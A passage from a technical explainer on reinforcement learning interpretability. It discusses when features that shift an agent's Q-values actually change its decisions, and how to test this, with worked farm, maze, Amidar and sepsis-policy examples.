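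The theory in the paper concerns the second kind. If Z is the output of the actor's feature layers and L is the identity of the training level, the expected gap in return between training levels and all levels is at most

√(2D² · I(Z;L) / N)

where N is the number of training levels, I(Z;L) is the mutual information, and D is a constant at least twice as large as any state value. An actor whose features carry no information about the level therefore has no expected gap. The formula is only an upper limit, however, so an actor that could identify every level might still ignore that information and generalize well.

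### How networks group states

Another way to look for value inside a network is to check which states it represents similarly. Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, trained a DQN agent and a PPO agent on a branching maze modelled on one neuroscientists built for mice. Each agent sees the maze from above and makes six left-or-right choices to reach a goal. The two networks had the same layers up to their outputs, and both learned to solve the task.

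The researchers compared two ways of pairing states:

- *Task symmetry* pairs states that play the same role once we relabel the actions. In a two-by-two grid with the goal in one corner, the two cells beside the goal form such a pair. Both are one step away, so they have the same value, but one requires a move up and the other a move right.
- *Shared action* pairs states in which the same action is best, whatever their values.

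They recorded each layer's activity in every state, subtracted the average, and measured the cosine similarity between the patterns for each pair of states, which is 1 when two patterns point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The DQN represented symmetric states similarly, but not states that shared an action. PPO represented states that shared an action similarly, but not symmetric states, even though its actor and critic shared their layers. Its critic's value estimates were also less accurate than the DQN's.

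The two pairings mostly picked out different states; otherwise the result would mean little. Only 2.4% of all pairs were symmetric, while 30% shared a best action. Symmetric pairs also shared a best action 62% of the time, which accounts for some of the similarity between same-action states in the DQN. But only 5% of the pairs that shared an action were symmetric, so symmetry can't explain PPO's grouping.

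DQN and PPO also differ in that PPO learns from its current policy's moves, while a DQN reuses old ones. Halvagal and colleagues therefore trained a third agent, SARSA(n), which learns Q-values from its current policy's moves. In a smaller maze, it grouped states by symmetry as the DQN did, which suggests that learning values causes the grouping. To help this agent learn, they used potential-based shaping with a potential based on distance from the goal. This shouldn't have affected the comparison, because symmetric states are equally far from the goal, so their values shift by the same amount.

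The pattern was less clear in other tasks, where the researchers used mirror images as a rough substitute for exact symmetry:

| Task | Agent | More alike if they share an action? | More alike if they are mirror images? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole (balancing a pole on a cart) | DQN | Yes | Yes |
| Cartpole | PPO | Yes | No |
| Pong | DQN | No | Slightly |
| Pong | PPO | Yes, in the later layers | No |

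In Cartpole, the DQN also grouped states by action. This is hard to reconcile with its grouping of mirror-image states, since a pole leaning left and one leaning right normally need opposite pushes.

Similarity alone doesn't show whether value affects the choice. Suppose the last hidden layer of a DQN has two units, x and y, and the outputs are Q₁ = x + y and Q₂ = x − y. Changing x shifts both outputs equally, so only y determines which is larger.

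| State | x | y | Q₁ | Q₂ | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| B | 10 | −1 | 9 | 11 | 2 |
| C | −10 | 1 | −9 | −11 | 1 |

States A and B have a cosine similarity of 0.98 but require different actions, while A and C have a similarity of −0.98 and require the same action. These similarities make the network seem organised around value, but x does not affect its choice. A DQN whose Q-values vary much more between states than between actions might show the same pattern even if value information did not affect its decisions.

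PPO's grouping by action doesn't rule out value information affecting its choices. Averaging similarities over many pairs could hide a weak response to a value-only feature, and that response might be enough to change a close decision. The maze experiment also tested the networks on the maze they had learned, so it doesn't show what they would do in an unfamiliar one.

### When value sets the size of an update

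Value can also affect a policy without being an input to it, by weighting the policy's training updates. A policy-gradient agent can weight each update by either the Q-value or the advantage of the action taken. Both give the same average update direction, as the earlier algebra showed, but agents learn from limited samples, so the actual updates can differ.

On the farm, the Q-values are 16 for watering and 13.5 for waiting. Both are positive, so an update weighted by Q-values makes whichever action the agent took more probable. Pests lower these weights to 11.5 and 9, which makes the updates weaker. If advantages are the weights instead, watering gets +0.5 and waiting gets −2, with or without pests.

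*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) studies how this difference affects the features an agent relies on. In one task, an agent in a corridor of seven cells, numbered 0 to 6, has to collect a key near the start and then open a door at the far end. It observes its location and whether it has the key. Opening the door earns 1, and reaching it without the key earns nothing. During training the agent starts close to the key, so a competent agent nearly always has the key when it reaches cell 6 and can do well by moving right there without checking for it.

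The test starts the agent in cell 6 without the key. The agent should turn back, but one that relies only on its location walks into the door.

Moving right in cell 6 has a Q-value of 1 with the key and 0 without it. Updates weighted by Q-values therefore reinforce moving right when the agent has the key and have no effect when it doesn't. Advantages give different weights if the agent represents only its location. When it moves at random, the weights are 0.305 with the key and −0.695 without it. When it takes the best action 90% of the time, they are 0.006 and −0.994. Moving right with the key, which is the common case, then hardly changes the policy, while a rare attempt without the key strongly discourages moving right.

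Suau trained agents with PPO and with a simpler policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, on this task and two other small grid worlds. The comparison is between updates weighted by Q-values and updates weighted by advantages. It doesn't involve a DQN, since all the agents learned policies directly. Both groups could do the original tasks, but when the test forced them off their usual route, the agents trained on advantages did well and those trained on Q-values did poorly. When Suau changed only the key feature, the action probabilities changed more in the agents trained on advantages.

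The agents trained on Q-values stopped depending on a feature that should affect the choice and relied instead on location, which had been a reliable proxy for it during training. The experiment shows that the shared part of the value can affect what a policy learns, even though it cancels out of the average update. It doesn't show a value-only feature controlling the policy.

The benefit of using advantages disappeared when PPO rescaled them within each batch, as most implementations do. Larger batches helped the agents trained on Q-values in two of the three tasks. Suau designed or chose all three tasks to expose the problem and draws no conclusions about more complex tasks.

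### Value that can be decoded but isn't used

Researchers often test what information a network's internal activity contains by training a *decoder*, a simple model that predicts some quantity from that activity. If a decoder can predict the state value, the activity contains enough information to work it out, but the agent may still choose its actions without using that information.

In *From Memories to Maps*, for example, Fang and Rajan (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on many small navigation tasks. In each task, the network receives a record of earlier exploration, including any rewards found, and has to choose the best action from a new position. Its weights stay fixed during a new task, so it has to learn from the record alone. This is called in-context reinforcement learning. The network was trained only to predict the best action, without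 a critic or value targets.

In a five-by-five grid, a linear decoder could predict the state value accurately, but it did better when the researchers defined value by straight-line distance to the goal than when they defined it by the available moves. The network seemed to represent where things were, which a decoder could use to estimate value. Other tests suggested that the network works out the angle from its position to the goal and moves in that direction.

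The network also learned to navigate branching mazes with 127 positions. In these mazes, the decoder was reliable only within two or three steps of the reward, too short a range to guide the agent through the rest of the maze. The network appeared to mark the remembered moves on the path from the entrance to the reward. It went back towards the entrance by default when it was off that path, which is the right move in most positions.

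To test what the decisions required, Fang and Rajan blocked the network's access to selected memories. In the grid, blocking the second layer's access to memories near the agent or the goal made the network's choices worse, while blocking those in between had little effect. They concluded that the agent doesn't follow a gradient of values. The decoder's short range supports this directly in the mazes, but the evidence from the grid is less direct because they removed memories, not the value signal itself. A stricter test would be to alter only the activity the decoder uses to estimate value and check whether the action changes.

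### When a value-only feature can change behaviour

Value information inside a network is therefore a problem only when it shifts the network's action scores or probabilities unevenly and by enough to change a choice. If an agent always takes the highest-scoring action, a small uneven shift does not change its choice where the gap between the top two scores is wide. In a softmax agent, any uneven shift in the scores changes the action probabilities.

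The choices that are easiest to flip are usually those where a mistake reduces the return least. If the agent's estimated gaps between action values are close to the true ones, a leak too small to overcome a wide gap can cause only small mistakes. In the corridor, one wrong step at a distance of 10 reduces the return by 0.018. But a feature that stays the same for a whole episode, such as a background, can bias the agent toward the same action at every step. An agent that always walks away from the goal loses the entire return of 0.914.

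A leak is more likely to matter in unfamiliar states, for two reasons. First, the feature can take a value outside the training range, like the heavy infestation, and the network's errors for different actions may no longer nearly cancel. Second, a familiar value can appear in a new combination, like a black background on a level with a different layout, and the agent may repeat a move that the background predicted in training. Training on more varied levels reduces the second risk by making the background a poor guide to the right move. Using separate networks for the actor and critic removes one reason for the actor to represent the background, but the actor still receives the background as input and can learn to rely on it.

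In Amidar, the score is on the screen at every step and only goes up during normal play, so it can indicate how far the game has progressed. An agent could learn to use it to track which passages it had already covered. Resetting the score or making it count down would then show familiar digits at the wrong stage of the game, and random digits could produce scores the agent had never seen.

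## How to test which kind of dependence an agent has

Atrey and colleagues changed the score digits on the screen and found that the score affected how their Amidar agent played. If the experimenter also records the value the agent gives every action, the same kind of experiment can show whether a feature affects a trained agent's values, its decisions, both or neither.

### The procedure

For an agent that computes Q-values, the test has five steps:

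1. Choose a feature and another value that it could plausibly take.
2. Record the Q-values of all the available actions before and after the change, keeping the other features the same.
3. Split the changes into their mean, which all the actions share, and a remainder for each action.
4. Check whether the chosen action, the action gap or the action probabilities have changed.
5. Repeat with other values of the feature and in many other states.

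Suppose an agent has three actions with Q-values of 10.0, 9.0 and 8.0, and changing a feature turns them into 7.0, 6.1 and 4.9.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value before | 10.0 | 9.0 | 8.0 |
| Q-value after | 7.0 | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| Change | −3.0 | −2.9 | −3.1 |
| Mean change | −3.0 | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Remainder | 0 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Softmax probability before (temperature 1) | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
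| Softmax probability after | 65.4% | 26.6% | 8.0% |

The squared changes add up to 27.02, of which the mean change accounts for 3 × 3.0² = 27.00 and the remainders for 0.02. The feature therefore has a large effect on the values but very little on the decision. The action gap falls only from 1.0 to 0.9, so an agent that takes the highest-valued action makes the same choice as before, and a softmax agent's probabilities move by about two percentage points at most.

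The remainders also show how close the choice came to changing. If their squares add up to R, no two actions can have moved relative to each other by more than √(2R), which is 0.2 here. A change with these remainders can't alter the choice in any state where the action gap is wider than 0.2.

With an actor-critic agent, we can test for decision dependence by comparing the actor's probabilities before and after the change, and for value dependence by comparing the critic's estimates. If the action is a quantity, we compare the amounts instead of probabilities. The test has to use the agent's own policy, because that policy can depend on a feature that doesn't affect the optimal action. For example, the irrigation policy in Wang and colleagues' simulated farm multiplies the optimal amount of water by a factor that grows with the weight of the crop. In their example state, raising the crop weight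 from 0.44 to 0.54 increases irrigation from 0.67 to 0.78, while the optimal amount stays at 0.74.

### Choosing the change and the states

Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change to an image. A *distortion* alters pixels without altering anything in the game, such as the blurred patches used to make many saliency maps. A *semantics-preserving* change alters the game but keeps the concept under study, such as mirroring the bricks in Breakout to see whether the agent still aims at a tunnel. A *fat-hand* change accidentally alters other relevant things. For example, moving the player also changes its distance from every enemy.

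Distortions can produce images the game would never show, and the network's response to them may be poor evidence of how it behaves in ordinary play. The results can also depend on the colour of the patch, as they did in Huber and colleagues' Atari benchmark. It is safer to edit the game's internal state and let the game draw the new screen, as long as the edit doesn't change anything else the agent could use.

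The size of the change to a feature matters too. In the braking-car task, Wang and colleagues found that larger changes gave a feature a non-zero score at more time steps, because they could push the car past its braking point from further away. But the peak score fell, because their measure divides the difference in action by the size of the change, and that difference is always the same in a car that either accelerates or brakes at full strength. A test for decision dependence doesn't need this division. We can try values across the feature's whole range and note which one closest to the current value changes the action.

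To summarise the results over many states, it helps to fix the set of states in advance. If two agents generate their own states, a difference between them could come from which states they visit rather than from how they use the feature. Rachum and colleagues define a *behaviour measure* as a number computed from a policy that shows how strongly the policy exhibits some pattern of actions. In their examples, the measure is an average over a fixed set of observations, so computing it doesn't require the agent to play again. A suitable measure here is the share of states in the fixed set in which changing the feature changes the action.

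An average can also reveal patterns that no single state shows. Rachum and colleagues imagine a music recommender that plays the same song for 10% of queries. Each of those recommendations may be fine on its own, but together they point to a fault.

Finding no change in any tested state doesn't prove that the agent ignores the feature. If we draw 1,000 states independently and changing the feature never changes the action, we can be about 95% confident that it would do so in fewer than 0.3% of states drawn the same way. Consecutive frames from one game are nearly identical, so 1,000 of them would justify much less confidence.

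### Adding a known function to every Q-value

We can also test the explanation method itself. Take a copy of the trained agent and add a function of one feature to the Q-value of every action:

Q̃(s,a) = Q(s,a) + g(x)

Here x is the feature and g is any function. Since g(x) is the same for every action, the contrasts and the agent's behaviour stay the same. An explanation of the agent's choices must therefore be the same for the copy and the original.

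Suppose we copy the farm agent and add 100 to both of the copy's Q-values whenever the gate is red. In a field with dry soil, no pests and a red gate, the copy's Q-values are 116 for watering and 113.5 for waiting, so it waters, as the original does. To score the gate, we compare this field with one that differs only in having a green gate.

| Score for the gate | Original agent | Copy with the added function |
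|---|---|---|
| Change in Q(water) | 0 | 100 |
| Half the sum of squared changes in both Q-values | 0 | 10,000 |
| Change in Q(water) − Q(wait) | 0 | 0 |
| Change in the probability of watering | 0 | 0 |

The first two methods fail the check because they now rank the gate above everything else, although it has no effect on either agent's actions.

Researchers have published this check for image classifiers, and the same algebra applies to Q-values. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function of the image to every logit leaves a classifier's probabilities unchanged but can change the logits' gradients arbitrarily. They recommend that pixel-deletion tests measure changes in probabilities or accuracy, not logits.

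Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, tested this on VGG19, a standard image classifier. They added up the activity of the units in the top left corner of the last pooling layer, multiplied the total by 10 and added the result to every logit. They then drew heat maps with Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method. For a picture of a football, the map of the logit now highlighted the top left corner instead of the ball, while the map of the probability stayed the same. The same thing happened in their other examples.

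An earlier test in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) works similarly. It adds a constant to every input and adjusts the first layer to compensate. This gives two networks with identical outputs, and their explanations can then be compared.

Several details matter when we apply the check to a reinforcement-learning agent:

- The copy has to stay frozen. Lerma and Lucas show that a classifier's training loss is unaffected by their added term, so training wouldn't remove it. In a DQN, the extra 100 would be a prediction error, and further training would correct it.
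- The added function shouldn't be too large. Many networks store numbers with about seven significant digits. Adding a million to the Q-values in the corridor would round away the gap of 0.018 between the two steps.
- The agent has to choose by comparing differences between Q-values. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2011) calls such policies *advantage-based* and notes that they include almost all those used in reinforcement learning. An agent that chose actions in direct proportion to their Q-values would be an exception. Adding 100 to values of 2 and 1 would lower its probability of taking the first action from 67% to about 50%.

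If the added values need to be correct predictions, reward shaping with the potential −g(x) produces the same shift. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that this also holds for the soft Q-function, which includes a bonus for keeping the policy random.

A blank map would also pass this check, so we need a second check in which a good explanation should change. Suppose we subtract 3 from Q(water) alone whenever the gate is red. Watering is then worth 13 and waiting 13.5, so the agent waits at red gates. An explanation of its choice should now include the gate.

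Explaining a probability passes the first check but can make every feature look unimportant when the agent is nearly certain. With two actions and a temperature of 1, the gradient of the probability p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the contrast. If the action gap is 10, that factor is about 0.000045. The gradient of the contrast doesn't shrink in this way. When there are many actions, explaining a single logit can make a feature look important even if it changes every logit equally and so leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) gives an example of an input that has a large effect on the logits and none on the probabilities. It is therefore worth reporting both the contrasts and the probabilities.

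### Near ties and rescaled values

In the worked example, the actions shared more than 99.9% of the squared change. This figure alone can't settle whether the decision changed. If the second action had started at 9.95 instead of 9.0, the same change would have given

(10.00, 9.95, 8.00) → (7.00, 7.05, 4.90)

The mean and the remainders are the same as before, but the agent now switches to the second action. So we have to compare the remainders with the action gap, not the mean. A switch at such a narrow gap is still decision dependence.

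A feature can also rescale the values of two actions, for example from (2, 1) to (4, 2). The best action stays the same, but a softmax agent's probability of taking it rises from 0.73 to 0.88. The test can therefore give different results for the same network if it samples actions from the softmax during training but always takes the best action once deployed. The test should use the same rule for choosing actions that the agent used when it acted.

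### Redundant sensors

Changing one feature at a time can miss redundant features. Suppose the farm has two moisture sensors, both reading dry. One agent averages the two readings, and another treats the soil as dry if either sensor reads dry. The table shows Q(water) − Q(wait) for each agent.

| Sensor readings | Agent that averages | Agent that needs one dry reading |
|---|---|---|
| Both dry | 2.5 | 2.5 |
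| One dry, one moist | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Both moist | −2 | −2 |

Both agents keep watering if only one sensor's reading changes, but they wait if both readings change. A single change reduces the first agent's action gap from 2.5 to 0.25, a sign that it is closer to waiting. The second agent's values don't change until both sensors read moist. By the definition used here, neither sensor affects its decision in this state, though each does in a state where the other already reads moist.

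Shapley values can detect this kind of redundancy because they also count what a feature adds when others are hidden. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* compares two versions of its road-sign car. One uses only the arrow and picks a direction at random when the arrow is hidden. The other turns right if it sees either the arrow or the distance. At the first junction, the arrow scores 0.5 and the distance scores 0 for the first car, while each scores 0.25 for the second.

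We could also change features in pairs, but an agent with 47 features has 1,081 pairs, and changing two sensors at a time could miss a dependence on three redundant ones. It takes fewer tests to group features that measure the same thing, such as all the moisture sensors, and change each group together.

### Correlated features

Records of an agent's behaviour can make a feature seem to affect its choices when it doesn't. Suppose half the fields are dry, and the gate is red in 90% of dry fields and 10% of moist ones. One agent waters whenever the soil is dry, and another waters whenever the gate is red.

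| | Agent that uses the soil | Agent that uses the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Waters in fields with a red gate | 90% | 100% |
| Waters in fields with a green gate | 10% | 0% |
| Effect of repainting a green gate red | None | Waters |

The first two rows come from *conditioning*, which means comparing the fields where the gate happens to be red with those where it is green. The difference is large for both agents. The last row comes from *intervening*, which means changing the gate and leaving the soil alone. Only intervening shows which agent uses the gate.

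Conditioning instead measures how well we could predict the agent's action from the colour of the gate. That might be enough if we only want to forecast what the agent will do in similar fields, but it doesn't show what would happen if a farmer repainted the gates.

Changing only one input can also produce an impossible state, as with the braking car's two distances, so we should state which features we held fixed and which we let adjust.

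### Effects on later actions

A feature can affect a later action without changing today's. Suppose a forecast predicts frost in three days, and covering the crop will reduce the agent's reward by 1. The forecast lowers the value of both watering and waiting today by about the same amount, so a test of today's action would classify the forecast as affecting only the value. But in three days, the agent will cover the crop because of the forecast.

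We can find such effects by running the simulation twice, with and without the frost, using the same random events both times, and comparing the actions at every step. Wang and colleagues describe a way to do this without a simulator. They fit a causal model of one step to the agent's records and chain copies of it, so that a change at one step carries through to later ones. Their method requires knowing in advance which features can affect which others.

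How long the change lasts also matters. If we alter a single observation and then restore it, an agent without memory can behave differently later only if the alteration changed its action at that moment. A DQN that takes the last four frames as input could respond to the altered frame for three more frames, and an agent with a recurrent network might respond much later. Atrey and colleagues warn that their method wouldn't work well for repeated interventions on recurrent agents, because the agent could remember earlier interventions.

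### When one option has a fixed payoff

So far, pests have never been a reason for anything the farm agent does. That changes if we add a third action, selling the field today for 10.

| Harvest lost to pests | Q(water) | Q(wait) | Q(sell) | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 13.5 | 10 | water |
| 5 | 11.5 | 9 | 10 | water |
| 10 | 7 | 4.5 | 10 | sell |

Pests lower the values of watering and waiting equally but don't change the price of the field. When they would destroy 10 units of harvest, the agent sells because of them, but they still don't explain why it prefers watering to waiting.

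The same applies to a chess program that can resign, or a driving agent that can hand control to a person. Fog might lower the value of every way of driving by about the same amount without changing the value of handing over. It would then give the agent a reason to hand over, but no reason to steer left rather than right.

These cases are consistent with the rule about shared shifts, which requires the shift to include every available action. A test that covers only the usual actions can give the wrong result if it leaves out an exit that the agent rarely takes. The same problem arises when the exit is outside the agent, as when a separate program calls a human operator whenever the critic's estimate falls below some limit. A feature that affects only the value can then change what the whole system does.

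### Testing a policy for treating sepsis

*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) tests how a trained policy's choices depend on its inputs. The policy treats sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in a simulation built from about 17,000 patient records. The simulation has 716 clinical states, each described by 47 features such as blood pressure and age. Every four hours, the policy chooses one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. The reward is 1 if the patient survives and 0 otherwise.

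COOL-MC is a tool that works out every state a policy can reach and calculates the exact probability of outcomes such as survival. Gross trained a PPO agent, starting from examples of optimal treatment, and found that its patients survive with probability 0.8751. No policy can do better in this simulation, and the worst possible one achieves 0.633. But this result doesn't show which features the policy uses, so Gross applied two further methods:

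- *Feature pruning* sets all the network's connections from one input to zero and recalculates the survival probability.
- *Permutation importance* shuffles one feature's values between observations, keeps the other features fixed, and measures how the policy's actions change. COOL-MC can then label each state with its most important feature.

The amount of fluid the patient had received in the previous four hours was the top feature in both tests. Pruning it reduced survival the most, and permutation ranked it first in 93.4% of states. Gross suggests that the policy may have learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. Such a policy could fail wherever past doses are a poor guide to how ill the patient is.

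Both methods assess a feature through the policy's actions, so neither detects a feature that affects only the value. Permutation directly tests for decision dependence. Pruning measures the effect on survival, so it would miss a feature that only switches the policy between equally good treatments. But it includes effects on later actions, because it recalculates the outcome of the whole course of treatment.

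The study gives good evidence that the policy's choices depend on the previous dose, but weaker evidence that they depend little on the patient's condition. Many of the clinical features probably overlap, so shuffling them one at a time could understate their combined effect, as with the two moisture sensors. Shuffling also creates unusual combinations, such as mild symptoms with a very large previous dose. And if the network receives doses as raw numbers, they may vary over a much wider range than the other inputs, so shuffling them would disturb the network more. Shuffling all the clinical features together while keeping the dose fixed would test more directly whether the policy largely ignores the patient's condition.

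The simulation is a benchmark, and Gross warns against using it to guide medical practice. COOL-MC works only with a discrete set of actions and a policy without memory, and it becomes slow when the number of states is very large.

Two other studies use the tool. *COOL-MC* (2026), on managing a hospital's stock of blood platelets, also replaces one of the policy's actions with another and recalculates the risks of running out and of overstocking. This compares the two actions' real consequences without relying on the agent's own Q-values. *COOL-MC* (2026), on maintaining a network of bridges, found that the policy responded to the condition of bridge 1 even when a different bridge had deteriorated most. It also found that reducing the ten-point scale for a bridge's condition to three or five levels caused no measurable loss of safety, so the policy didn't need most of the detail in a feature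 it clearly used.

### When the value is what needs explaining

People often want to know why an agent's forecast is poor, and a value-based explanation answers that question. If the farm agent's forecast drops from 15.5 to 11 because of pests, the farmer needs to hear about the pests. An explanation that mentioned only the soil, which determines the watering, would leave out the reason for the poor harvest. Similarly, an operator warned that a delivery vehicle will probably be late needs to know the reason for the predicted delay. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* notes that the person making such a prediction may use information that the agent doesn't. For example, the distance on a road sign helps predict when a car will arrive, even if the car follows only the arrow.

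Value explanations also suit programs that plan by comparing the states they could reach. Such a program may choose a move because the value network gives the resulting position a higher value than the alternatives. A feature present in all of those positions can cancel out in the comparison, so the explanation should address the difference between two positions' values rather than one position's value alone.

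Another use is auditing the value network, or critic. Its mistakes can matter because it guides the actor's training. To find them, we can change a feature and compare the change in the critic's estimate with the change in the reward the agent actually earns over many episodes. On the farm, adding pests should lower both by 4.5.

In Ninja, by contrast, suppose we painted the background of the 24-step level blue and the critic's estimate fell from 7.86 to 6.05, but the agent still finished in 24 steps. The critic would then be using the background to predict the level's length. A saliency map of the critic's output that highlighted the background would be correct, whether or not the actor responds to the background.
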